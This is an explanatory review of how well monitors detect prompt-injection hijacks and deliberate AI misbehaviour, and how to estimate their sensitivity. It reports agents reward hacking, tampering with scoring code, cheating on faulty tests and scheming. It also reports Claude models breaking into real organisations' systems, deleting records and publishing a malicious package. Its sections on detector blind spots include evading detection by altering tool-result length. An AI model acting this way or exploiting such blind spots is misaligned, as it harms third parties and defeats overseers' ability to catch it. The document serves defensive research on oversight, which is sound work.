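Moving from the top row to the bottom lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%. The 27% reflects how many hard negatives Pinjari and Saint-Germain chose to generate, not how often such cases occur in practice. An agent that pays invoices would presumably produce more of them than one that summarises meetings.

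Failed attacks raise a different problem, because it is debatable whether an alert about one is false. If agents obeyed 8% of injections, there would be 11 or 12 failed attacks for every hijack. On AgentDojo, the Llama version of the monitor flagged 90% of hijacks and 21% of failed attacks. At those rates, it would raise almost three alerts about failed attacks for every alert about a hijack. A security team may want to know about failed attacks, but precision would be much lower if the evaluator counted alerts about them as false.

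### When an agent gets new tools

Companies regularly give their agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test set that use a tool the detector saw in training. To lower coverage, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools from the detectors and left the sessions otherwise unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
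|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detectors' ranking reversed as coverage fell. By 48% coverage, the sequence detector no longer led the combined detector, and the combined detector no longer led the behaviour detector, which ignores tool names. With no familiar tools, the sequence detector's precision at a 2% attack rate could not exceed 0.03, even if it caught every hijack.

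When Abbasi and colleagues removed a whole domain, such as banking, from the training data, unfamiliar tools pushed the sequence detector strongly towards classifying harmless sessions from that domain as attacks. The detector has a placeholder for unknown tools, but every tool in its training data was known, so training never gave the placeholder a useful value. The combined detector had a similar problem because its tool counts were all zero, which never happened in training.

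Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training reduced this problem by teaching the sequence detector to work without them. Its AUROC stayed at 0.943 with familiar tools and fell only to 0.794 when no tools were familiar, while its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. But 0.794 is below the behaviour detector's 0.830, so a company that replaces all its tools might do better with the simpler detector.

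Thresholds can also fail when a detector has no untrained inputs. Another detector used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of each step as numbers, so even a new tool name gave it some information. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% on familiar domains but 10.6% on web tasks when they were left out of training. At a 2% attack rate, that would cut its precision from about 0.94 to at most 0.16. On banking tasks, it instead missed most hijacks, catching only 34.5%.

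An operator could reset the threshold without labels to restore the old number of alerts. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 sessions from each new domain. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks, even though the number of alerts would have looked normal.

The 50% crossing point may be specific to AgentDrift, where no two domains share a tool. When Abbasi and colleagues held out parts of AgentDojo instead, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector.

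### From one benchmark to another

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. As a control, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on part of AgentDojo and tested them on other AgentDojo tasks:

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
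| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

The control in the last column shows that hijacks in AgentDojo are not inherently hard for most of the detectors to detect, though the behaviour detector was fairly weak on the control too.

The text detector had learned patterns that came from how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5% of hijacked ones, a difference produced by the generator and unrelated to hijacking. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones. Searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998, but they also appear in 94.7% of failed attacks, so the search detects attempted hijacks whether or not they succeed. Google's flu model similarly picked up search terms whose only link to flu was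 that they peaked in winter.

The monitor did transfer, with an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that judging whether an action serves the user is closer to the real question than looking for patterns in the data, although their design can't establish this. Both versions also use large language models with far more general knowledge than the trained detectors. Meta had also evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated these scores.

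The monitor ranked sessions well, but its alerts were not reliable. With Llama, it flagged 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 0.096. With Claude, it flagged 3.8%, which would give a precision of 0.32, but the 95% interval is wide (0.20 to 0.59) because there were only 392 harmless sessions. Before running the monitor, Abbasi and colleagues predicted that the whole interval would lie below 0.5 on both benchmarks, which held for Llama but not for Claude. The Claude version did worse than the Llama version on AgentDrift, which has many hard negatives, so a good result on one benchmark did not guarantee a good result on the other.

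A detector can sometimes catch attacks from a source it wasn't trained on. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that screen each tool result before the agent reads it. With its false-positive rate set to 1% on each benchmark, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, which consists of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data had included more than 1,000 BIPIA-style examples. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that resembles tool results, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo, although a search of its public training sources found none of AgentDojo's attack templates. Liu concludes that the training text has to resemble what the detector will screen.

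False-alarm rates were more predictable than detection rates. Detectors that often flagged harmless tool results on one agent benchmark tended to do so on another. The false-alarm rates ranged from zero to 93%. A company can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on its own harmless data with little effort. It should count the tasks affected as well as the alerts, because one false alarm can stop a whole task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results, including a message confirming a password change. These false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

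### The checklist and what it leaves out

Abbasi and colleagues turn their findings into seven recommendations for evaluators:

1. Report AUROC together with prevalence-weighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%.
2. Describe the harmless sessions behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and the sensitivity for each attack pattern.
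3. Report tool coverage, and include a test in which many tools are new.
4. Fix thresholds without using test data, and hide some tool names in training if new tools are likely.
5. Include a simple text detector to expose giveaways in the data, and alter any cue that an attacker controls.
6. Accompany each test on a second benchmark with a control trained on that benchmark, and state how failed attacks count.
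7. Test released monitors in the same way, using their built-in rules.

An average detection rate can hide a near-total failure on one attack pattern, so separate figures for each pattern matter. A simple detector that Pinjari and Saint-Germain built for AgentDrift caught 88% of hijacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent noticed and returned to its task.

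The checklist doesn't cover timeliness, which the study could not measure because it scored only finished sessions. AgentDrift labels every step, which would let evaluators count the harmful actions an agent took before the first alert.

The attacks in the study were also fixed in advance, while a real attacker can adapt to the detector. The trained detectors relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker partly controls. When Abbasi and colleagues changed that length in hijacked sessions, the combined detector's sensitivity fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence detector's fell to zero. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have fooled an agent, so the result only hints at how much adaptation matters. Only one of the eleven evaluations they audited had tested attackers who adapt.

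AgentDrift's labels are another weak point. AgentDrift prompted a language model to write a specified kind of session, and software checked that the labels followed the right pattern, but not that the attack made sense. A language model also reviewed the sessions but misjudged the hard negatives. People checked 1,200 of the 12,536 sessions by hand. The AgentDojo recordings come from working agents, but one model from May 2024 accounts for 81% of the hijacks. Newer agents may behave quite differently when an injection succeeds.

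### AutoMonitor-Bench

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, first released in January 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors for three kinds of misbehaviour other than hijacking: unsafe or insecure answers, giving in to a misleading hint, and exploiting loopholes in a task. Half of the benchmark's 3,010 samples contain misbehaviour, and each of these has a harmless counterpart.

The benchmark scores each monitor by its miss rate, which is one minus sensitivity, and its false-alarm rate, which is the false-positive rate. A reader can convert the two to precision at any prevalence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the lowest miss rates. With a prompt that asked only for a yes-or-no answer, it missed 15% of misbehaviour and flagged 36% of harmless samples. At 2% prevalence,

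precision = (0.02 × 0.85) ÷ (0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.36) = 0.046

The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

| Prompt | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 15% | 36% | 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.0024 |
| With labelled examples | 11% | 46% | 0.66 | 0.038 | 0.0019 |
| With quoted evidence | 7% | 58% | 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.0016 |

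At 0.1% prevalence, the yes-or-no prompt would produce about 424 alerts for each real case. Asking the monitor to quote evidence halves the misses but lowers precision, perhaps because the monitor then finds something to quote even when the agent hasn't been hijacked.

These precision figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because many of the harmless samples answer a request that contains a misleading hint or a loophole. That makes them closer to hard negatives than to everyday traffic. Some of the labels may also be wrong. For unsafe answers to questions, Yang, Hu and colleagues used an older dataset in which people had chosen the better of two replies, and the better reply isn't always harmless.

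Across the 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Yang, Hu and colleagues see an inherent tension between safety and usefulness, but the correlation compares different models and doesn't measure what happens when one model becomes stricter. The monitors answer only yes or no, so the benchmark can't show whether a stricter threshold would remove most of the false alarms. The benchmark also focused on cheaper models, and stronger ones have come out since.

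Training a monitor on known kinds of misbehaviour mainly helped it detect those kinds. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on loophole-seeking in code rose from 49% to 86%. Training on their full set of 153,581 samples, which contained no loophole-seeking, left the miss rate on loophole-seeking at 70%, still worse than before training. A test on insecure code alone would have shown perfect sensitivity without revealing the decline.

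## Classifiers for deliberate misbehaviour by AI models

An AI model can break its developer's rules even when no attacker is instructing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has recorded agents tampering with the code that scored their work instead of improving the work. The agents could say afterwards that this was against the rules. In *Misalignment classifiers* (2025), Griffin and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, propose that companies search their own transcripts for such cases. A misalignment classifier is a language model that flags a transcript if the agent seems to have done something it knew the developer's specification forbade.

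Griffin and colleagues want to learn how often current models misbehave in real use and to gain practice for later monitors that may have to block dangerous actions. They concede that it would be hard to base a safety argument on such a classifier, because nobody yet knows how to test one rigorously.

### Why intent is hard to label

A coding agent might create a security hole by passing unchecked input to a database. This is clearly deliberate if the agent wrote in its notes that it saw the danger and welcomed the opportunity, but if the notes don't mention the danger, the same code could be a careless mistake. A reviewer who has only the transcript may therefore be unable to establish what the agent intended.

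A monitor for one concrete outcome, such as a leak of confidential data, is easier to test than a classifier for deliberate misbehaviour. Testers can run an agent in a closed environment, check whether data leaked, and count how many of the leaks the monitor flagged. No such check exists for whether a model intended to misbehave. When testers look for the classifier's mistakes, they tend to find transcripts so ambiguous that nobody can say whether the classifier was wrong.

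Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the same problem for deception. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog, though both cause false beliefs. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to vary the situation, for example by changing what the other party seems to know, and see whether the behaviour changes. Experimenters can do this in a laboratory, but a reviewer of live transcripts usually sees each situation only once.

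Researchers often get examples of deception by telling a model to play a deceptive character. Smith and colleagues doubt that these examples involve any intent to deceive, since the model may only be following instructions in a story. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an AISI report also found that many such tests rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions.

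Griffin and colleagues still think the scoring-code cases are clear enough to be useful, and that a classifier could reliably find clear cases even if it can't resolve the unclear ones. But its measured accuracy would then apply only to the clear cases.

### Fixing the number of alerts

In the AISI method, the operator sets the threshold so that the classifier flags about 0.1% of ordinary data, or 1,000 transcripts per million. Reviewers then read the alerts to measure precision. The other 99.9% is too much to read, so they estimate sensitivity on separate collections of known misbehaviour.

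Before a company has live data, it needs a stand-in. Griffin and colleagues assembled about 3,000 transcripts: 2,000 public chatbot conversations, 471 agent runs in which the agent simply did its task, and 526 runs from METR. In 26 of the METR runs the agent was reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate each transcript from 1 to 100, and read the ones with the highest ratings:

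| Alert rate | Alerts read | Clear misbehaviour | Ambiguous | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 25 | 6 | 14 | 5 |

In the second row, precision is 24% if the ambiguous alerts count as false positives and 80% if they count as true positives. More than half of the alerts were ambiguous. Most of those involved users trying to get around a chatbot's rules, agents writing code that could be used for good or bad purposes, or models making up answers.

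At the 0.1% alert rate, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 85%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. It was 7% for METR's reward-hacking examples. It was also low for simulated sabotage of code, which surprised Griffin and colleagues because those examples were high-stakes.

A fixed alert rate limits sensitivity, because even a perfect classifier can't catch more events than it raises alerts. Sensitivity therefore can't exceed the alert rate divided by the prevalence. The stand-in data contained 26 known cases, and three alerts could cover at most 12% of them. The 1% rate allowed enough alerts to cover all 26, but reviewers confirmed only six clear cases, so the limit doesn't explain all the misses. In live data, the limit matters only if misbehaviour occurs in more than about one transcript in 1,000.

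The threshold is uncertain because it is based on only three alerts. The 95% interval for a rate of three in 3,000 is about 0.02% to 0.29%, so a threshold meant to give 1,000 alerts per million could give between 200 and 2,900. Griffin and colleagues list this as a caveat, and also say that they chose the mix of ordinary data somewhat arbitrarily, that changing it greatly affects the detection rates, and that they had hardly tuned the classifier's prompt. Live data would quickly resolve the uncertainty about the threshold, but would not solve the problem of measuring sensitivity.

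### Invented examples

The known misbehaviour for a sensitivity test can come from real incidents, from artificial situations that tempt a model to misbehave, or from simulations in which someone instructs a model to misbehave. Real incidents are the most convincing, but a collection of them includes only those that someone noticed. Tempting situations take a lot of work to build, and a model may misbehave in only one run out of 100. Simulations can cover any behaviour researchers think of, but they may not resemble real misbehaviour, just as seeded outbreaks in public health may not resemble real outbreaks.

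In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors developed on invented transcripts detect scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, in agents working with real software. Language models wrote 2,000 transcripts, half with scheming and half without. The researchers used these to choose and refine the monitors' prompts, then tested the monitors on 7,500 agent runs. A program checked whether the agent had carried out its secret task, so those labels did not depend on anyone's reading of a transcript.

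Monitors chosen on the synthetic examples did detect scheming in the more realistic runs, which is encouraging evidence that synthetic examples contain some of the right signal. Trying a range of simple prompts worked as well as heavy automated optimisation, and further optimisation only overfitted the monitors to the synthetic data. The results provide little evidence about sensitivity in real use, however, because the agents in the test runs had been told to misbehave and their secret tasks were deliberately blatant. Storf and colleagues also excluded about 49% of the runs with a secret task because the agent had not completed it, although a company would want to know about an agent that tried and failed to sabotage its code.

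The test set was half scheming, so it can't show precision at realistic prevalence either.

### What 3,000 clean readings establish

Estimating a classifier's performance in live use requires live transcripts, including some that it did not flag. Suppose a company has a million transcripts. The classifier flags 1,000, and staff read them all and confirm eight cases of misbehaviour. They also read a random 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misbehaviour.

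Drug researchers have a shortcut for interpreting a result of zero, called the rule of three. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/n. The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance that n random readings are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the clean result leaves plausible:

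p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 transcripts read, the upper limit on the rate of missed events is 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed events in 999,000 transcripts. With 8 events caught, sensitivity is 8 ÷ (8 + missed events), so it could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 100%.

Misbehaviour turned up in 0.8% of flagged transcripts and probably occurs in no more than 0.1% of unflagged ones, which would make it at least eight times as common among flagged transcripts. But there are 999 times as many unflagged transcripts as flagged ones, so even a very low rate among them could mean that the classifier missed nearly all the misbehaviour.

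To show that sensitivity is at least 50%, staff would have to rule out more than eight misses. By the rule of three, that would take about 375,000 readings (3 × 999,000 ÷ 8) without finding a miss. At ten minutes each, this is around 30 years of full-time work for one person.

| Sensitivity to be shown | Misses allowed | Clean readings by the rule of three | Clean readings by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
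| At least 10% | 72 | 42,000 | 40,000 |
| At least 25% | 24 | 125,000 | 113,000 |
| At least 50% | 8 | 375,000 | 283,000 |
| At least 80% | 2 | 1,500,000 | 631,000 |

The rule of three assumes an infinite pool, so its last figure exceeds the number of transcripts. The exact calculation accounts for each transcript being read only once. It requires less reading, but still more than most companies would pay for. If the original 3,000 transcripts had included one bad one, the result would be worse, with a best estimate of 333 missed events and a sensitivity of about 2%.

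Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no procedure can avoid this reading by studying the flagged cases alone. Suppose every unflagged transcript is harmless in one world and bad in another, while the flagged transcripts are identical in both. Someone who reads only the flagged transcripts sees the same evidence in both worlds and must reach the same conclusion. A limit that holds in both worlds must therefore allow for every unflagged transcript being bad. This is an extreme form of partial verification bias.

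They also prove that reading unflagged items at random is close to the best possible approach. To rule out m misses among N unflagged items, an auditor needs a number of readings roughly proportional to N/m, even when choosing each item based on the previous ones. The proof assumes that readers never make mistakes and that nobody adjusts the classifier after seeing the audit's results. If engineers use a missed case to improve the prompt, they need a fresh sample to evaluate the new version.

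Random sampling from all the transcripts, flagged or not, requires no less reading. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the variance of a sensitivity estimate made this way as S(1 − S)/(Nε), where S is the sensitivity, N the number of transcripts read and ε the prevalence. If S is 50% and one transcript in 10,000 is bad, reducing the standard error to ten percentage points requires reading 250,000 transcripts, which would contain about 25 bad ones.

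### Reading the likeliest transcripts first

A classifier gives every transcript a score, and transcripts just below the threshold are presumably more likely to contain misbehaviour than those with the lowest scores. Reviewers can therefore sample higher-scoring transcripts more heavily. To avoid a biased estimate, they weight each sampled transcript by one divided by its chance of selection.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates the share of views that go to images that break its rules. Every day, the company samples images in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model labels them. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

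Suppose the company with the million transcripts tries something similar. It divides the unflagged transcripts into 50,000 with middling scores and 949,000 with low scores, and splits its 3,000 readings between the two groups. Again, every transcript it reads is clean.

| Group | Transcripts | Readings | Most misses, by the rule of three | One bad reading would stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling scores | 50,000 | 2,500 | 60 | 20 transcripts |
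| Low scores | 949,000 | 500 | 5,700 | 1,898 transcripts |

If all the missed events have middling scores, there are at most 60 and sensitivity is at least 12%, well above the earlier lower bound of 0.8%. If some have low scores, the company knows less than before, because 500 readings can't rule out thousands of misses among the low-scoring cases. Weighted sampling saves work by assuming that the score helps to locate the events the classifier missed. That assumption is reasonable for near misses but doubtful for a new kind of misbehaviour that the classifier doesn't recognise, which could score as low as harmless work.

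A misleading score does not bias the weighted estimate, as long as every transcript has some chance of selection. Pinterest guarantees this with a small minimum weight. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the risk score much less informative left the estimate almost unbiased but widened its 95% interval by 63%. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the score's fourth power favoured high scores too strongly and made the interval 2.9 times as wide as under proportional sampling, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights.

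Labelling errors are more dangerous. If staff wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless transcripts as deliberate misbehaviour, the random sample of 3,000 would contain about three false events, and the company would infer around 1,000 misses that never happened. Pinterest relabels the sampled items after a sudden rise and sends the most influential ones to experts. A company auditing for intent would need a similar check, but its experts may not agree.

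Another approach is to estimate the total number of cases by comparing two incomplete records, as Buehler and colleagues suggested for outbreaks. If one classifier finds 20 real cases, another finds 10, and five are on both lists, the second found a quarter of the first one's cases. If the two work independently, the second probably found a quarter of all cases, which puts the total at 40. But two language models may easily overlook the same cases, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to actions missing from an agent's logs and warns that it can fail without the result showing it. With only the two ordinary activity logs, the method's interval contained the right answer in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the agent had changed made it possible to count the missing actions.

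### When misbehaviour spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work, so one agent's misbehaviour can lead to another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which correct code would always fail one faulty test. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to get round the tests.

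Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated every time, and 64 others always submitted honest code. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the agents cheated. Three rounds later, 30% did when the honest agents gave no warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

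That comparison alone doesn't prove that the neighbours caused the cheating, but other experiments changed only what an agent saw. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to the team's shared record, cheating by GPT-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

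It is less clear how strongly misbehaviour spreads outside such experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that picked up exploits from one another on a message board. It notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of the apparent spread may come from agents that would have cheated anyway. Either way, the bad transcripts an auditor sees come in clusters.

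The rule of three still works if staff draw their 3,000 transcripts one at a time from the whole million, because the draw itself supplies the randomness. It fails if they read whole team runs, which is tempting because complete runs are easier to follow. Twelve runs of 250 agents also contain 3,000 transcripts, but provide only 12 independent observations. If all 12 are clean, up to 22% of runs could still contain misbehaviour.

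Sampling a single task can mislead in the same way. When Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An auditor who sampled only that problem would have found no cheating, although it had been common on the first.

Clustering also makes a month without misbehaviour weaker evidence about the next one. Suppose the million transcripts come from 4,000 runs of 250 agents each, and staff read them all and find no misbehaviour. If agents misbehave independently, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three expected events in the next million transcripts. If misbehaviour spreads to 30% of the agents in a run once it starts, the bound is about three bad runs with 75 events each, or 225 events in total.

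The eight confirmed cases need the same scrutiny. If they all came from one run, they show how the classifier handles one incident but are weak evidence of its sensitivity to others. But a cluster also gives the classifier many chances to detect an incident. If it catches each bad transcript independently with a probability of 10%, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. Staff can then read the transcripts of agents that worked alongside the one it caught. They must not add those transcripts to the random sample, or they will overestimate how common misbehaviour is.

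The problem becomes much easier when nobody has to judge intent, as Vaid's own labels show. A program flagged code that seemed to cheat, and language models that were not told the experimental condition read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. After a revision, at least 99.4% were correct in the next six experiments. The main results count only flagged cheats that a reader confirmed, so any cheats that the program missed would make the reported rates too low.

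### Misbehaviour that nobody has defined

All these methods assume that someone can tell the classifier what to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of what happens when no one does. Some agents on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, had looked up the correct fix in the project's stored history instead of working it out. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action, it labelled the action a routine step, and it identified the problem only after they described the exploit.

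Their tool, Hodoscope, doesn't decide what counts as misbehaviour. It looks for actions that are unusually common in one group of transcripts, much as MUSES looks for new symptom topics in hospital notes. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests. A language model summarises each action in two lines, leaving out details of the particular project, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map. It then calculates, for every point on the map:

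difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A person reviews the actions in an order that favours large differences but also spreads across the map, so that the first 20 are not all alike.

Because the tool makes no yes-or-no judgments, Zhong and colleagues don't report sensitivity or precision. They measure how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour:

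| Test | Share of actions that were misbehaviour | Rank of first hit with Hodoscope | Rank of first hit in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |

The saving is between 6-fold and 23-fold. The tool also discovered a new flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the test's designers removed. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers fixed this flaw, the scores of five models fell, and MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%. Finding a flaw that had inflated published scores is stronger evidence of the tool's value than the two rediscoveries.

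The ranks somewhat overstate how well Hodoscope performed, because Zhong and colleagues counted only within the group that contained the misbehaviour. Commit0 had 15 models, and a reviewer who didn't know which to suspect might have read an action from each before reaching the right model. The misbehaviour was also fairly common. If it occurred in one action in 10,000, a random search would take about 10,000 readings, but nobody has shown that Hodoscope would do much better. The researchers warn that behaviour confined to a very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. The tool also loses its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often, because it has no difference to find. Reviewers can't tell from the rank of the first hit how many other kinds of misbehaviour remain undiscovered.

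Reviewers can turn what they find this way into a description for an ordinary classifier. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope to the prompts of monitors for cheating on ImpossibleBench. The AUROC of GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, rose from 0.62 to 0.68. For GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger one, it fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have narrowed the stronger model's detection to those particular cheats, as training on insecure code did for the small monitor in *AutoMonitor-Bench*.

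## Anthropic's search for real incidents in its own transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its records for cases where a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's computers. A break-in is more concrete than deliberate misbehaviour, because staff can confirm it from the commands in the transcript and the victim can check its own systems. The first search still missed an incident, and Anthropic's published figures are not enough to establish the sensitivity of a much larger search.

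### Three incidents, then a fourth

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic started reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, staff had identified three incidents involving six runs.

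All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner company that built the exercises.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, Anthropic found that its July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, which the company disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

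| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real |
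| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, could not abort the task, and broke into an outside organisation's machine |

The July search therefore found three of the four known incidents. Its sensitivity depended on the share of incidents that lay in the transcripts it covered and the share of those that it recognised. It missed the January break-in because it did not cover that transcript, so a better classifier would not have found it. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not have found it either, because the sample would have come from the same 141,006 runs.

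Anthropic found the gap only because staff had compiled a list of transcripts for another reason. A company could look for such gaps deliberately by comparing the transcripts it has searched with its computing or billing records, which should include every session.

### Screening 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from non-cyber evaluations, training sessions and helper agents. An initial filter searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Anthropic reports that this scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

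The filter's escalation rate was 9.2 ÷ 481, or about 1.9%, which is one transcript in 52. The prevalence of known break-ins depends heavily on which transcripts one counts:

| Transcripts | Number | Runs with a known break-in | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Wider scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Passed to Claude for review | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |

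These figures assume one transcript per run, although a run with helper agents may produce several.

A cheap filter makes a search of this size affordable. If Claude's review cost ten cents a transcript, reviewing all 481 million would cost $48 million, while reviewing the 9.2 million selected by the filter would cost $920,000. The filter also made break-ins 52 times as common among the transcripts Claude reviewed as in the full set.

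Real break-ins were still extremely rare. Claude's false-positive rate would have to be below one in 1.3 million for even half of its alerts to be real break-ins. At a rate of 0.1%, it would send staff about 9,200 harmless transcripts along with the seven real ones. Anthropic's account of the scan omits how many transcripts Claude flagged, so Claude's precision and alert burden are unknown.

Two-stage screening lowers sensitivity because an incident has to pass both stages. If the filter kept 95% of incidents and Claude recognised 90% of those, the scan would catch 85.5%. The choice of filter also limits what the clean result covers. An agent that sabotaged code inside a sealed environment might leave no web address in its transcript, in which case the filter would remove the transcript and Claude would never review it.

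The rate of one in 69 million is an average over all 481 million sessions, so it doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it has the opportunity. Most of the sessions probably offered no such opportunity, and in many of them nobody had asked the model to hack anything. The UK's AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. AISI's count is broader than a count of break-ins because it covers any action outside the exercise's intended scope. But the gap between the two rates is so wide that the setting must matter far more than the average over all transcripts suggests.

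### What finding the same four incidents proves

Suppose the four known incidents were a random sample of all the incidents in the 481 million transcripts. If the scan's sensitivity is s, its chance of finding all four is s⁴. Setting that to 5% gives the lowest sensitivity that the result leaves plausible:

s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%

A scan that missed more than half of all incidents could therefore still have found these four. Counting the seven runs separately would raise the lower limit to 65%, but four of those runs involved the same model making the same mistake about the same company, so they are not independent tests.

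The overlap between two searches gives a more hopeful estimate of the total. The earlier searches and the wider scan found the same four incidents, so the estimate is 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, which would mean none were missed.

Both calculations assume that the known incidents were no easier to find than any unknown ones, which is unlikely here. Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the wider scan, and the filter looked for internet access, which all four involved. All four took place in exercises from the same partner, and the models didn't try to hide what they were doing. A break-in that happened some other way, or that the model described as routine work, could be missing from both lists. Google's revised flu model had a similar advantage when it matched the pandemic wave that Google had used to fit it.

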